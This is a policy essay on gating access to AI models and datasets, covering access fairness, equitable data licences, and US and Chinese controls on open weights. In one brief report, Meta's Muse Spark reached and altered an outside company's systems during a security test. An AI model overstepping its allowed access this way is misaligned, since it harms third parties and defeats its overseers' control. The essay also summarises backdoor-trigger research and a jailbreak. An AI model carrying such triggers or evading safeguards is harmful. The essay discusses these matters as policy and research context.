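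The sale of UK Biobank's data exposed the weak point of such environments, which is that users can take data out of them. Murray asked the charity to stop downloads from its current platform, which had evidently failed to contain the data. UK Biobank is now building an automatic check on exports and limiting file sizes. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws the broader lesson that institutions must monitor and answer for what happens to data after granting access, as well as reviewing people beforehand.

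A size limit on what researchers can take out might work better for AI weights than for health records. A table of patients can be as small as a legitimate set of results, but the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a researcher's findings about them fit in a short document. With such a limit, a developer could let outside scientists examine a model's internals with little risk that they would take the weights. The scientists would have to trust the developer to give them the same model that it sells.

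The third option comes from employees of the company Martian. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a legal requirement that every developer of a frontier model also publish a small "analog model" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many parameters, be trained on the same data, and then be distilled from the large model. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, including $70,000 for training, assuming the developer can reuse the data and equipment it assembled for the large model.

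The proposal depends on whether discoveries about a small model hold for a large one, and some do. A group that included one of the proposal's authors trained a hidden trigger into a model with half a billion parameters, so that a certain cue made it misbehave, then found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. After translation, the same adjustment worked on models three and six times as large, reducing the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%. Another group transferred adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

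These jumps in size are at most eightfold. An analog with 0.5–5% of the parameters would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original, so the proposal needs findings to transfer across a much larger difference in size than these experiments tested. A small model may also lack the abilities that make the large one worrying, in which case researchers couldn't use it to study them. Analogs would still be valuable to students and poorly funded laboratories, who could examine a close relative of a leading model on a single machine.

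None of the three would have helped Hugging Face's investigators much. They needed a strong model that would accept attack code, and they needed to keep the stolen credentials on their own machines. Hosted fine-tuning and secure environments both run on someone else's computers, and an analog would probably have been too weak.

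## Who is shut out, and can a gate be fair?

Developers usually set the same conditions for everyone who applies for a model, but some honest applicants find them much harder to meet than others do. A researcher at a rich university already has an official email address, a passport, a way to pay and a legal office. Someone who works alone in a poor country may have none of these and still be no more likely to misuse the model.

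### One application, two researchers

Two hypothetical applicants want to use the same gated model to recognise crop diseases in photographs. One works at a wealthy Swiss university. The other is an independent programmer in Mozambique, a low-income country whose official language is Portuguese. Few gates combine all six conditions below, but developers and data archives use each of them somewhere.

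| Condition | What the developer wants to know | Researcher in Switzerland | Programmer in Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | Whether a known body vouches for the applicant | Has one | Has only a free webmail address |
| Identity document | Whether the name is real | Uploads a passport | Has a national card that the checking software may not accept |
| Card payment | Whether the applicant can cover the fee | The university pays | Pays by mobile phone and has no card for foreign purchases |
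| Form in English | What the model is for | Writes English at work every day | Gives a short, vague answer in a third language |
| Signed agreement | Who is liable for a breach | The legal office signs | Has nobody to sign, and would be personally liable |
| Country or nationality | Whether the law and the licence allow access | Passes | Passes, though someone in France or China might not |

Only the nationality rule openly singles out a group. The other conditions look neutral, but they mostly measure how established applicants are, which is weak evidence of their intentions. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier, who works in a university laboratory, could pass nearly all of them.

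Small obstacles also add up. Suppose an applicant must meet six independent conditions and has the same chance of meeting each. If that chance is 99%, the chance of meeting all six is 94%. If it is 90%, the chance of meeting all six is 53%, so a nine-point gap at each step becomes a 41-point gap overall. These percentages are invented, and real obstacles aren't independent, since someone without an employer lacks both the email address and the signature. As a result, fewer applicants fail than this calculation implies, but the failures are concentrated among people who work alone.

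The people who write the rules tend to resemble the Swiss researcher. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, that discussions of standards for open AI take place mostly in English. Participants also need to understand licences and model documentation.

### Refusals at Meta's gate

The most visible recent refusals concern SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, Meta's models for finding and outlining objects in pictures and video. According to the notice on the *SAM 3.1* page, applicants must share their contact information, which Meta handles under its own privacy policy. Many refused applicants have appealed publicly on Hugging Face, and a large share of them give an address or employer in China.

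liangzi001, in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, writes as an independent developer in China who wanted the model for making three-dimensional characters and props. Meta gave no reason for its refusal. The developer then put up a public project page as evidence, but Hugging Face doesn't let refused applicants submit a corrected form, so the only option left was to ask Meta to reset the request.

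Belonging to an institution did not always get applicants access. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*, Cymbidiumssp, from Wuhan University, wanted to find waste dumps in satellite images. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart wanted to do robotics research at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The United States put that institute on a trade blacklist in 2020, so export law may explain the refusal, but the applicant had to ask whether some information was missing. Some refused applicants don't mention China. In *Request for reconsideration of SAM3 access*, Zhou, a student who wanted to outline muscles in medical images, names no country.

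Other users suspected that an applicant's country affected who got access. In early 2026, a thread in Hugging Face's SAM 3 discussions was titled, in Chinese, "Chinese users get refused". Another title alleged that Meta's decision depended on whether the applicant claimed to belong to an American university, and 27 people had given it a thumbs-up.

These complaints prove that Meta refused some people with ordinary purposes, but they can't show that it treats Chinese applicants differently. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants live in China, and Meta refuses one in ten from every country. Sixty of the 100 refused applicants will be in China, even though nationality played no part. People who get access also have no reason to post about it. Meta has published no approval rates by country or affiliation. It could probably calculate them, since several appeals list a country, employer and job title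 as if repeating answers from the form.

Applicants for Meta's Llama models have made similar complaints. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a self-taught student in France reports being refused in under 30 seconds, too fast for a person to have read the request. The student asked what the criteria were and whether applicants needed an institution, got no answer from Meta, and switched to one of Alibaba's Qwen models to continue the course. Another user, in *Resubmit Model Card for LLaMA 3.1 / 3.2 on Hugging Face*, describes being turned down for two versions of Llama and approved for a third. The user blamed badly completed forms. If that is right, Meta refused someone it was willing to trust because of a mistake on a form, and the user had no obvious way to correct it.

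Llama 4's terms also exclude people who live in the European Union and companies with their main office there, though both may use products that others build with the model. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision in 2024. The rule excludes some of the world's best-equipped universities but not the programmer in Mozambique, so gates don't always favour the rich. It is at least clear, and a French researcher can read it before spending time on an application.

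### What remains when the gate is gone

The main argument against worrying about any of this is that a gate is rarely the biggest obstacle. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three parts, which they call axes:

- **Resourcing** is whether people can get and pay for the computers, storage and electricity that a model needs.
- **Technical usability** is whether they can operate it, which depends on their skills and on how good the software around the model is.
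- **Utility** is whether the model is any use to them once it runs. Poor documentation limits what researchers can do with it, for example, and a model that knows no Makhuwa is little help to many Mozambicans.

Removing a gate changes none of these. The cost of running the ungated Kimi K3 shows how much is left. Solaiman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20% more memory than its own size, and their prices date from early 2025:

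1. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it needs roughly 1.87 terabytes of memory.
2. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes, so 14 of them would be enough. They normally come in servers of eight, which means buying 16.
3. At about $32,000 each, 16 cost $512,000, before paying for the servers, networking and cooling.

The same kind of estimate for DeepSeek v3, a leading open model of early 2025, came to $256,000. At full load, the 16 processors would also draw about 11 kilowatts continuously. Running them would require a reliable power supply and someone to maintain the system.

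People who will never own a machine that can run the model can still benefit from ungated weights, because any company may host the model and compete on price. But they depend on that company and probably still need a payment card.

The argument is much weaker for small models. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty laptops due out this autumn can run models of about 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. SAM 3 is small enough that one user asked for help running it on a laptop graphics card with four gigabytes of memory. Someone with a laptop and the skill to use SAM 3 may lack only Meta's approval. Gating a small model can therefore exclude more people who could have used it than gating a giant one, and small models usually give attackers less help.

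### Countries that build on other people's weights

Access rules also affect what whole countries can do. Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", which Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes as control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders. Very few can afford to start from scratch. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are developing large language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and four do both. More than half of these 40 therefore depend, at least partly, on weights that somebody else chose to publish.

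Hosted access leaves a country more exposed because the provider can withdraw it, or the provider's government can force it to. In June 2026 a US order shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and cut off allies, which Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls collateral damage. The provider also keeps records of what people asked. The Atlantic Council notes that in January a New York judge ordered OpenAI to hand 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* accepts that open weights carry real risks but values them because no single government can switch them off overnight.

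The strongest open weights now come from China, and Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that China is moving towards a system in which basic models stay free, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive ones are for domestic use only. If China withheld later releases, a national project based on Chinese weights could keep using those it had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind with each release it missed.

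Weaker countries may still gain from competition between leading AI companies. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) argues that these companies publish models for strategic reasons and keep much of their power when they do, but that their competition can also spread skills and technology to firms that could never have built the models. A gate based on nationality would cut off that benefit for everyone in the excluded country. Paperwork is a smaller problem for governments, which have lawyers and official email addresses, so a gate based on it mostly keeps out the country's students, freelancers and start-ups.

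### Terms that favour the less powerful

Some African researchers have designed licence conditions that require more of rich users than of poor ones. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that the same terms produce unequal results when some users have more resources than others. If volunteers publish recordings of their language for anyone to use, a large foreign company can turn them into a product within months. A local start-up has the same legal rights, but the foreign product may have taken the market by the time the start-up has raised the money for computers.

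Their answer is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL. It inspired the Esethu licence from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) introduced that licence along with a plan for spending the proceeds.

| | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the easier terms | Users in Africa and in any country the World Bank doesn't class as high-income | African companies; researchers anywhere, for non-commercial work |
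| What others must do | Provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, before using the data | Pay a fee for commercial use |
| What the benefit is for | The provider and its community decide; it can be money, computing, training or joint work | Making more data in isiXhosa or another African language |
| First dataset | Speech in Dholuo, from Kenya | Speech in isiXhosa, from South Africa |

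A university in California could therefore use the isiXhosa recordings for free, but would owe something for the Dholuo ones.

Any such scheme has to decide who counts as disadvantaged. In *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a review commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) observes that NOODL gives China the easier terms, although some of the world's largest AI companies are Chinese. Lelapa AI limited the group to Africa instead. Under Esethu, a company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. This definition is more precise, but a programmer who has never registered a business might struggle to prove that they meet either condition.

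Users may also find it hard to learn what NOODL allows. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from the research centre at Omino's university in Kenya, describes limits on where users from developing countries may sell, and a rule that they may pass on modified data only within Africa or other developing countries. On that reading, a Kenyan team couldn't share an improved dataset with a partner in France, which seems a severe restriction for a licence meant to help such teams.

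There is little evidence that these licences work. In April 2026 Tarkowski counted only one dataset under NOODL, but there is at least one other, *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of specialist vocabulary in South African languages. Nobody has published a record of what rich users have paid or provided under either licence, and Tarkowski considers it an open question whether communities could enforce the terms against a company that ignored them. If they can't, the obligations will fall mainly on foreign universities and other users who follow rules anyway.

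Esethu's plan for growth is only a projection, and its numbers don't add up. Rajab and colleagues suggest that reinvested fees could expand their dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and rises by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, that comes to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost. If new recordings cost as much per hour as the old ones, this would pay for about 1.6 more hours. The data themselves are useful. Training an existing speech recogniser on them cut its word errors from 35.6% to 31%, but it would have done so under any licence.

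The better argument for these licences is that some communities won't share their data without them. Rajab and colleagues cite a Namibian project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations and never released them, because no licence would have ensured that the people who made them benefited. Without a gate, a dataset like that would probably stay closed to everyone.

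Other African projects have chosen differently. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, has a standard open licence that allows any use with attribution, though the paper discusses NOODL and Esethu and acknowledges that standard licences often fail to protect local interests. The Ghanaian datasets in *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026), which include culturally protected Twi proverbs, require case-by-case approval for commercial use. That gives the community more control, but a small Ghanaian company has to wait for a decision just as a multinational does.

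Health archives help poorer researchers by charging them less. UK Biobank's reduced fee is 83% to 94% below its standard charges, but there are no published figures on how many researchers the discount has brought in. A low fee is also not enough for someone without an employer. dbGaP, for example, is free but requires a signature from the applicant's institution.

### What a fair gate would have to do

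A fair gate should give harmless applicants about the same chance of approval wherever they live and whoever employs them. Using the same form for everyone doesn't guarantee that. The failures described above suggest six ways to test whether a developer is trying to meet this standard.

| Test | What it does for applicants | What it may cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | They know whether to apply and what to send | Dishonest applicants can prepare better |
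| A deadline | They can plan, or look for a substitute | Reviewers may refuse hard cases to save time |
| Reasons for refusal | They can correct a mistake | Reasons may reveal what reviewers check |
| An appeal to a different reviewer | They have a remedy when the first reviewer is wrong | Staff time |
| A route without an institution | They can show their work instead of an employer's name | Checking takes longer |
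| Published outcomes by group | Outsiders can look for bias on their behalf | Figures for very small groups could identify people |

Refused applicants say Meta gave them no reasons and no working appeal. Both would be easy to improve. A developer can choose a reason from a short list, such as "incomplete form", "identity not confirmed" or "country excluded by law", without revealing how it detects fraud. The Harbin applicant would then have known whether to try again.

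A large company can afford to review appeals. If 100,000 people apply, the developer refuses 5%, and half of those refused appeal, there would be 2,500 appeals. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 830 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

Appeals also provide the best available measure of unfairness, because nobody can directly count how many of the people a gate turns away are harmless. If a second reviewer reverses 40% of refusals for independent researchers and 5% for university staff, the original reviewers were probably much worse at judging the independents. These figures miss people who never appealed or never applied, so the developer should also publish the number of applications from each group.

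The route for applicants without an institution is the hardest to design, because an employer's name saves reviewers a lot of checking. A developer could accept a record of public work, like the refused Chinese developer's project page, or a recommendation from researchers it already trusts. It could also offer hosted access while it checks the applicant. Recommendations help people who already know a trusted researcher, so they shouldn't be the only alternative to an institutional affiliation.

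Small developers may lack the resources for all this. Stinckwich and colleagues raise the same problem with standards for AI as a public good. They warn that requiring too much paperwork could favour well-resourced applicants, and they criticise existing proposals for not adjusting the requirements to an applicant's means. A university laboratory that publishes one modest model can't run an appeals office, but it can publish its criteria and use an automatic gate, which requires little from applicants and leaves no reviewer to treat them unfairly.

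## Can governments impose gates where developers compete?

A developer that gates a model while its competitors publish theirs loses users and delays hardly anyone. The French student whom Meta refused access to Llama carried on with a Qwen model. Requiring every developer to use the same gate could solve this, but no government has power over all of them. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and neither country yet stops its companies from publishing the weights of a highly capable model.

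### How many developers a rule has to cover

Suppose that ten developers can each build a comparable model, and each has a 30% chance of publishing the weights within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

A rule that stops seven of the ten from publishing raises the chance that none publishes to 0.7³, or 34%. Stopping nine raises it to 70%. The numbers are invented, but in this example a substitute will probably appear even if a rule covers most developers. The real odds may be worse, because developers watch one another. When nine companies gate their models, the tenth can win the users they turn away.

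To keep competition from undermining gates, a government rule would have to cover open-weight models as well as hosted ones, apply before publication, and reach foreign developers. A country that restricts only its own companies keeps their gates in place longer but does little to delay foreign substitutes.

Companies can't easily fix the problem by private agreement, since competitors who jointly hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

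### What the United States has tried

In 2024 the NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, examined whether to restrict open weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists possible restrictions, including a ban on publishing weights, export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and mandatory staged release. The agency warned that the risks would persist despite US restrictions if other capable countries did not restrict their models too. It recommended monitoring open models for the time being.

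In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. Under American export law, technology counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to share weights with a few vetted foreign laboratories that agreed to keep them private, but would not have needed one to put a similar file online for everyone.

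As Cheung and Wang recount, the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and no replacement had appeared by August 2026. The administration's policy, set out in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), was to encourage open-weight models.

Officials became more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic warned that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models (Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). It was a weaker version of an order he had dropped in May after his adviser David Sacks intervened. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the order expressly forbids officials from treating the review as a compulsory licence.

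### The June order against Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory restriction anyway. It sent Anthropic a private letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was apparently responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire explains that American law can treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter therefore affected foreign engineers in California as well as customers abroad.

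Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while only approved American institutions could use Mythos. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

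In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but said publicly, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral).

The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off hosted access, which it could not have done with weights that people had already downloaded. The episode also shows the collective problem, because Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promoted it as a model that anyone could use across borders, as Lawfare describes. Z.ai must have built the model long before, so the order didn't cause the release. GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute, about six months behind in overall ability, but a foreign company that had just lost access to Fable could download it immediately and keep it.

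The order also caused diplomatic friction. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the United States' power to cut off access overnight would damage both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies that sold it.

### The secret framework of August

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary reviews. It has not published the text, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. A review could last 30 days, during which the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used it. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

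The exemption extended to Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the adviser Joseph Hoefer, who said the voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption: users can strip the safeguards from open weights, which makes reviewing those safeguards less useful, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models.

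Within about a week, officials were planning to change the exemption. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by WIRED, says that a White House official expected the framework to cover open models in the coming months, once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Part of the motive was to help open models, because businesses might avoid them, even when they were cheaper, if only closed models could earn official approval. Officials also recognised that a month of tests could hold back development.

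It is unclear whether the planned threshold will stay at the level of GPT-5.6 or rise with each new closed model. Open models should reach a fixed threshold within months, given their recent lag behind closed models, but they may never reach a rising one.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without a published text, outsiders can't check which models it now covers. The program remains formally voluntary, though MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that companies can't freely refuse to take part when the government might respond with export controls. This threat is much stronger for an American company with a hosted model than for a Chinese company that has already published its weights.

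Binding federal rules face strong opposition. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led framework. Nolan (2026) reports that co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants the work done where the public can see and question it.

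### China's support for open weights, and its limits

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. So far, the government has decided that the benefits are worth the risks.

Cheung and Wang trace this policy partly to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States. Publishing models lets developers around the world help improve them, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to run the models well. Ministries, banks and the army can also use a model offline if they have its weights, so no foreign provider can cut them off. Companies have commercial reasons as well. A product director at Z.ai said that American customers wouldn't trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai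 had to publish its weights to enter that market.

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will restrict open models when dissidents can use them, though many observers expect it to. Whatever model they use, people in China still have to get past identity checks and surveillance to reach a large audience. He thinks a serious cyberattack on Chinese systems, or proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, is more likely to prompt restrictions. Even then, officials might require developers to remove dangerous training data or add safeguards instead of banning publication.

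Chinese officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, since leading American models are about six months ahead. That would give China time to stop a risky release. Relying on this lead is a gamble, though, because American companies might not notice a danger in time or might not disclose it, and six months is a short time to write and enforce a new rule.

Several Chinese legal scholars want tiered controls. At a meeting convened by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic open-source technology should only have to register it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish the technology most important to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons,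 that would bar a model's weights from publication, but neither proposal is law.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

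If even a simplified licence applied to new model weights, the Chinese government would have a checkpoint before publication, which the United States lacks. How much this slowed replication would depend on how often officials refused licences, and they might do so more often to protect China's technological lead than to prevent misuse. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

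| Measure | Is it compulsory? | Does it cover new open weights? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Yes | No, it exempted published weights | Withdrawn before it took effect |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | No, it covered two hosted models | Largely relaxed by July for Fable, less so for Mythos |
| US review framework, August 2026 | No | Not at first; officials planned to add the most capable | Text still secret in September |
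| Chinese draft export controls, October 2026 | They would be | Possibly, through simplified licensing | Draft |

### Published weights and free speech

American and Chinese export rules largely stop applying once technology is public. That makes sense for a scientific paper, since controlling something anyone can read would achieve little, but it means a government that wants to restrict a model has to act before the model is first published.

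In the United States, requiring permission to publish could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The NTIA collected arguments on both sides. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared weights to the code that a computer runs, and argued that people who publish weights are communicating information. American courts have treated source code as expressive in several cases. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Programmers often write source code for other people to read, but a person can learn little from reading weights, which can be a terabyte of numbers.

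Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go promptly to a judge and bear the burden of proof. A licensing system for weights that met those standards would also be fairer to applicants. A compulsory version of the August framework, with secret criteria, would be much harder to defend.

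### Where governments can still act

Governments can still control some of what people need to find and run a model after its weights are public. MacCarthy argues that people who want a banned model would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's computers, and that American law can reach both.

Controlling platforms has limits, since Meta's takedown requests couldn't stop LLaMA from spreading by torrent. Cloud companies are a better control point for the largest models, because few people own enough processors to run models like Kimi K3. Small models run on a laptop, so controls on cloud companies would do little to restrict them. Cloud companies would also have to learn what their customers were running, which would reduce the privacy that leads people to choose open weights.

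The US government has considered going further. Lawfare describes reports that the administration was weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could have hurt cybersecurity defenders. Hugging Face, for example, which hosts many Chinese models, used one of them to investigate the attack on its own systems in July.

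Controls on computing power work earlier, by making it harder for a competitor to train a substitute. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that these controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. That limitation matters less for a gate, which needs only a delay. If chip controls lengthened the gap between closed and open models from four months to eight, a gate that could hold that long would provide twice as much time.

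The same controls also gave China one of its reasons for publishing weights, so they may slow the training of substitutes while encouraging companies to release the ones they finish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still work after publication, but only if applied at the right points.

### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

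On 24 July 2026, while these restrictions were under discussion, a group of companies published an open letter defending open weights. The letter first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270, including OpenAI and Google (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. In their view, open models make businesses less dependent on a few providers and let many outside researchers find faults that a company might miss or hide in a closed model. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harm. They also want the law to distinguish between ordinary distillation, which they regard as a normal technique,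 and unlawful copying from closed models.

Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the Hugging Face investigation supports their point about defenders. Their request to wait for demonstrated harm is harder to accept, because nobody can withdraw a published model after it has caused a disaster.

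Anthropic didn't sign. In its reply, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models for its own army and police. Gating open models wouldn't prevent this, because the government could build them without publishing any weights.

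Anthropic instead supports tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Anthropic sells hosted access, so it would gain if the tests kept strong open competitors off the market. But its own models would have to pass too, and the tests would provide evidence to settle part of its disagreement with the letter's signatories. Anthropic says less about what should happen when an open model fails, and a compulsory test only provides information unless a government can then stop the model's publication.

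### Should open weights face the same review?

MacCarthy argues that a government must be able to ban models that fail. He also objects to exempting open weights from American reviews, citing Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 reached an outside company's systems and altered them, after a testing firm had set up the test incorrectly. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the August exemption, deciding to publish them would have exempted the model from review, even though nobody could recall it after release.

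Reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing the weights, so that the review measures what the public would receive. This is a better answer to the usual objection, that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, than MacCarthy's response that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too. That response is true but not very persuasive, since removing safeguards is much easier for someone who holds the weights.

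MacCarthy also compares a ban on dangerous weights to gun control, which works in many countries although some criminals still get guns. The comparison supports his claim that an imperfect ban can deter people, especially opportunists and ordinary companies. But it understates the difficulty of enforcement, because weights, unlike guns, can be copied a thousand times at almost no cost.

The voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act already advises developers of open and closed general-purpose models to take core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, go further and propose tiered release, in which a model becomes more open only with credible evidence that its developer can manage the risks. They note that one company can freely publish, often after little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Shared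 standards would stop developers from gaining an advantage by holding themselves to weaker ones.

Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is reasonable for highly capable models, because publication is irreversible, but applying it to every developer could keep harmless models closed. They therefore want rules to separate advanced models from the many smaller ones, some of which are smaller by a factor of hundreds. Governments would still have to agree on the tiers, because if only Europe enforced them, European users could download the same model from a developer elsewhere.

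### Trading antitrust relief for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has the opposite concern, that American companies publish too few models. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, it attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases, which developers can't plan around.

Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute would grant this protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

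This gives companies a reason to accept evaluation without forcing every developer into the scheme. It would also, by design, produce more substitutes for gated models. The new American models would add little risk if they were only about as capable as Chinese ones already online, but the institute wants them to beat the Chinese models, be safe to publish, and reveal no valuable secrets. It admits that the range of models meeting all these conditions may be narrow. The evaluators would also need to be able to delay a release without the company losing its antitrust protection, or the schedule would pressure them to approve it.

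### Why the rules need both countries

The institute's trade would not bind Chinese developers. Compulsory testing would not bind them either if only the United States adopted it, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because an outbreak would threaten China too.

MacCarthy suggests the United States could gain leverage by making safety tests a condition of entering its market. That condition would matter little to a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from American users. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue other companies earn by hosting their models, so it might matter more to them.

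After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they would be.
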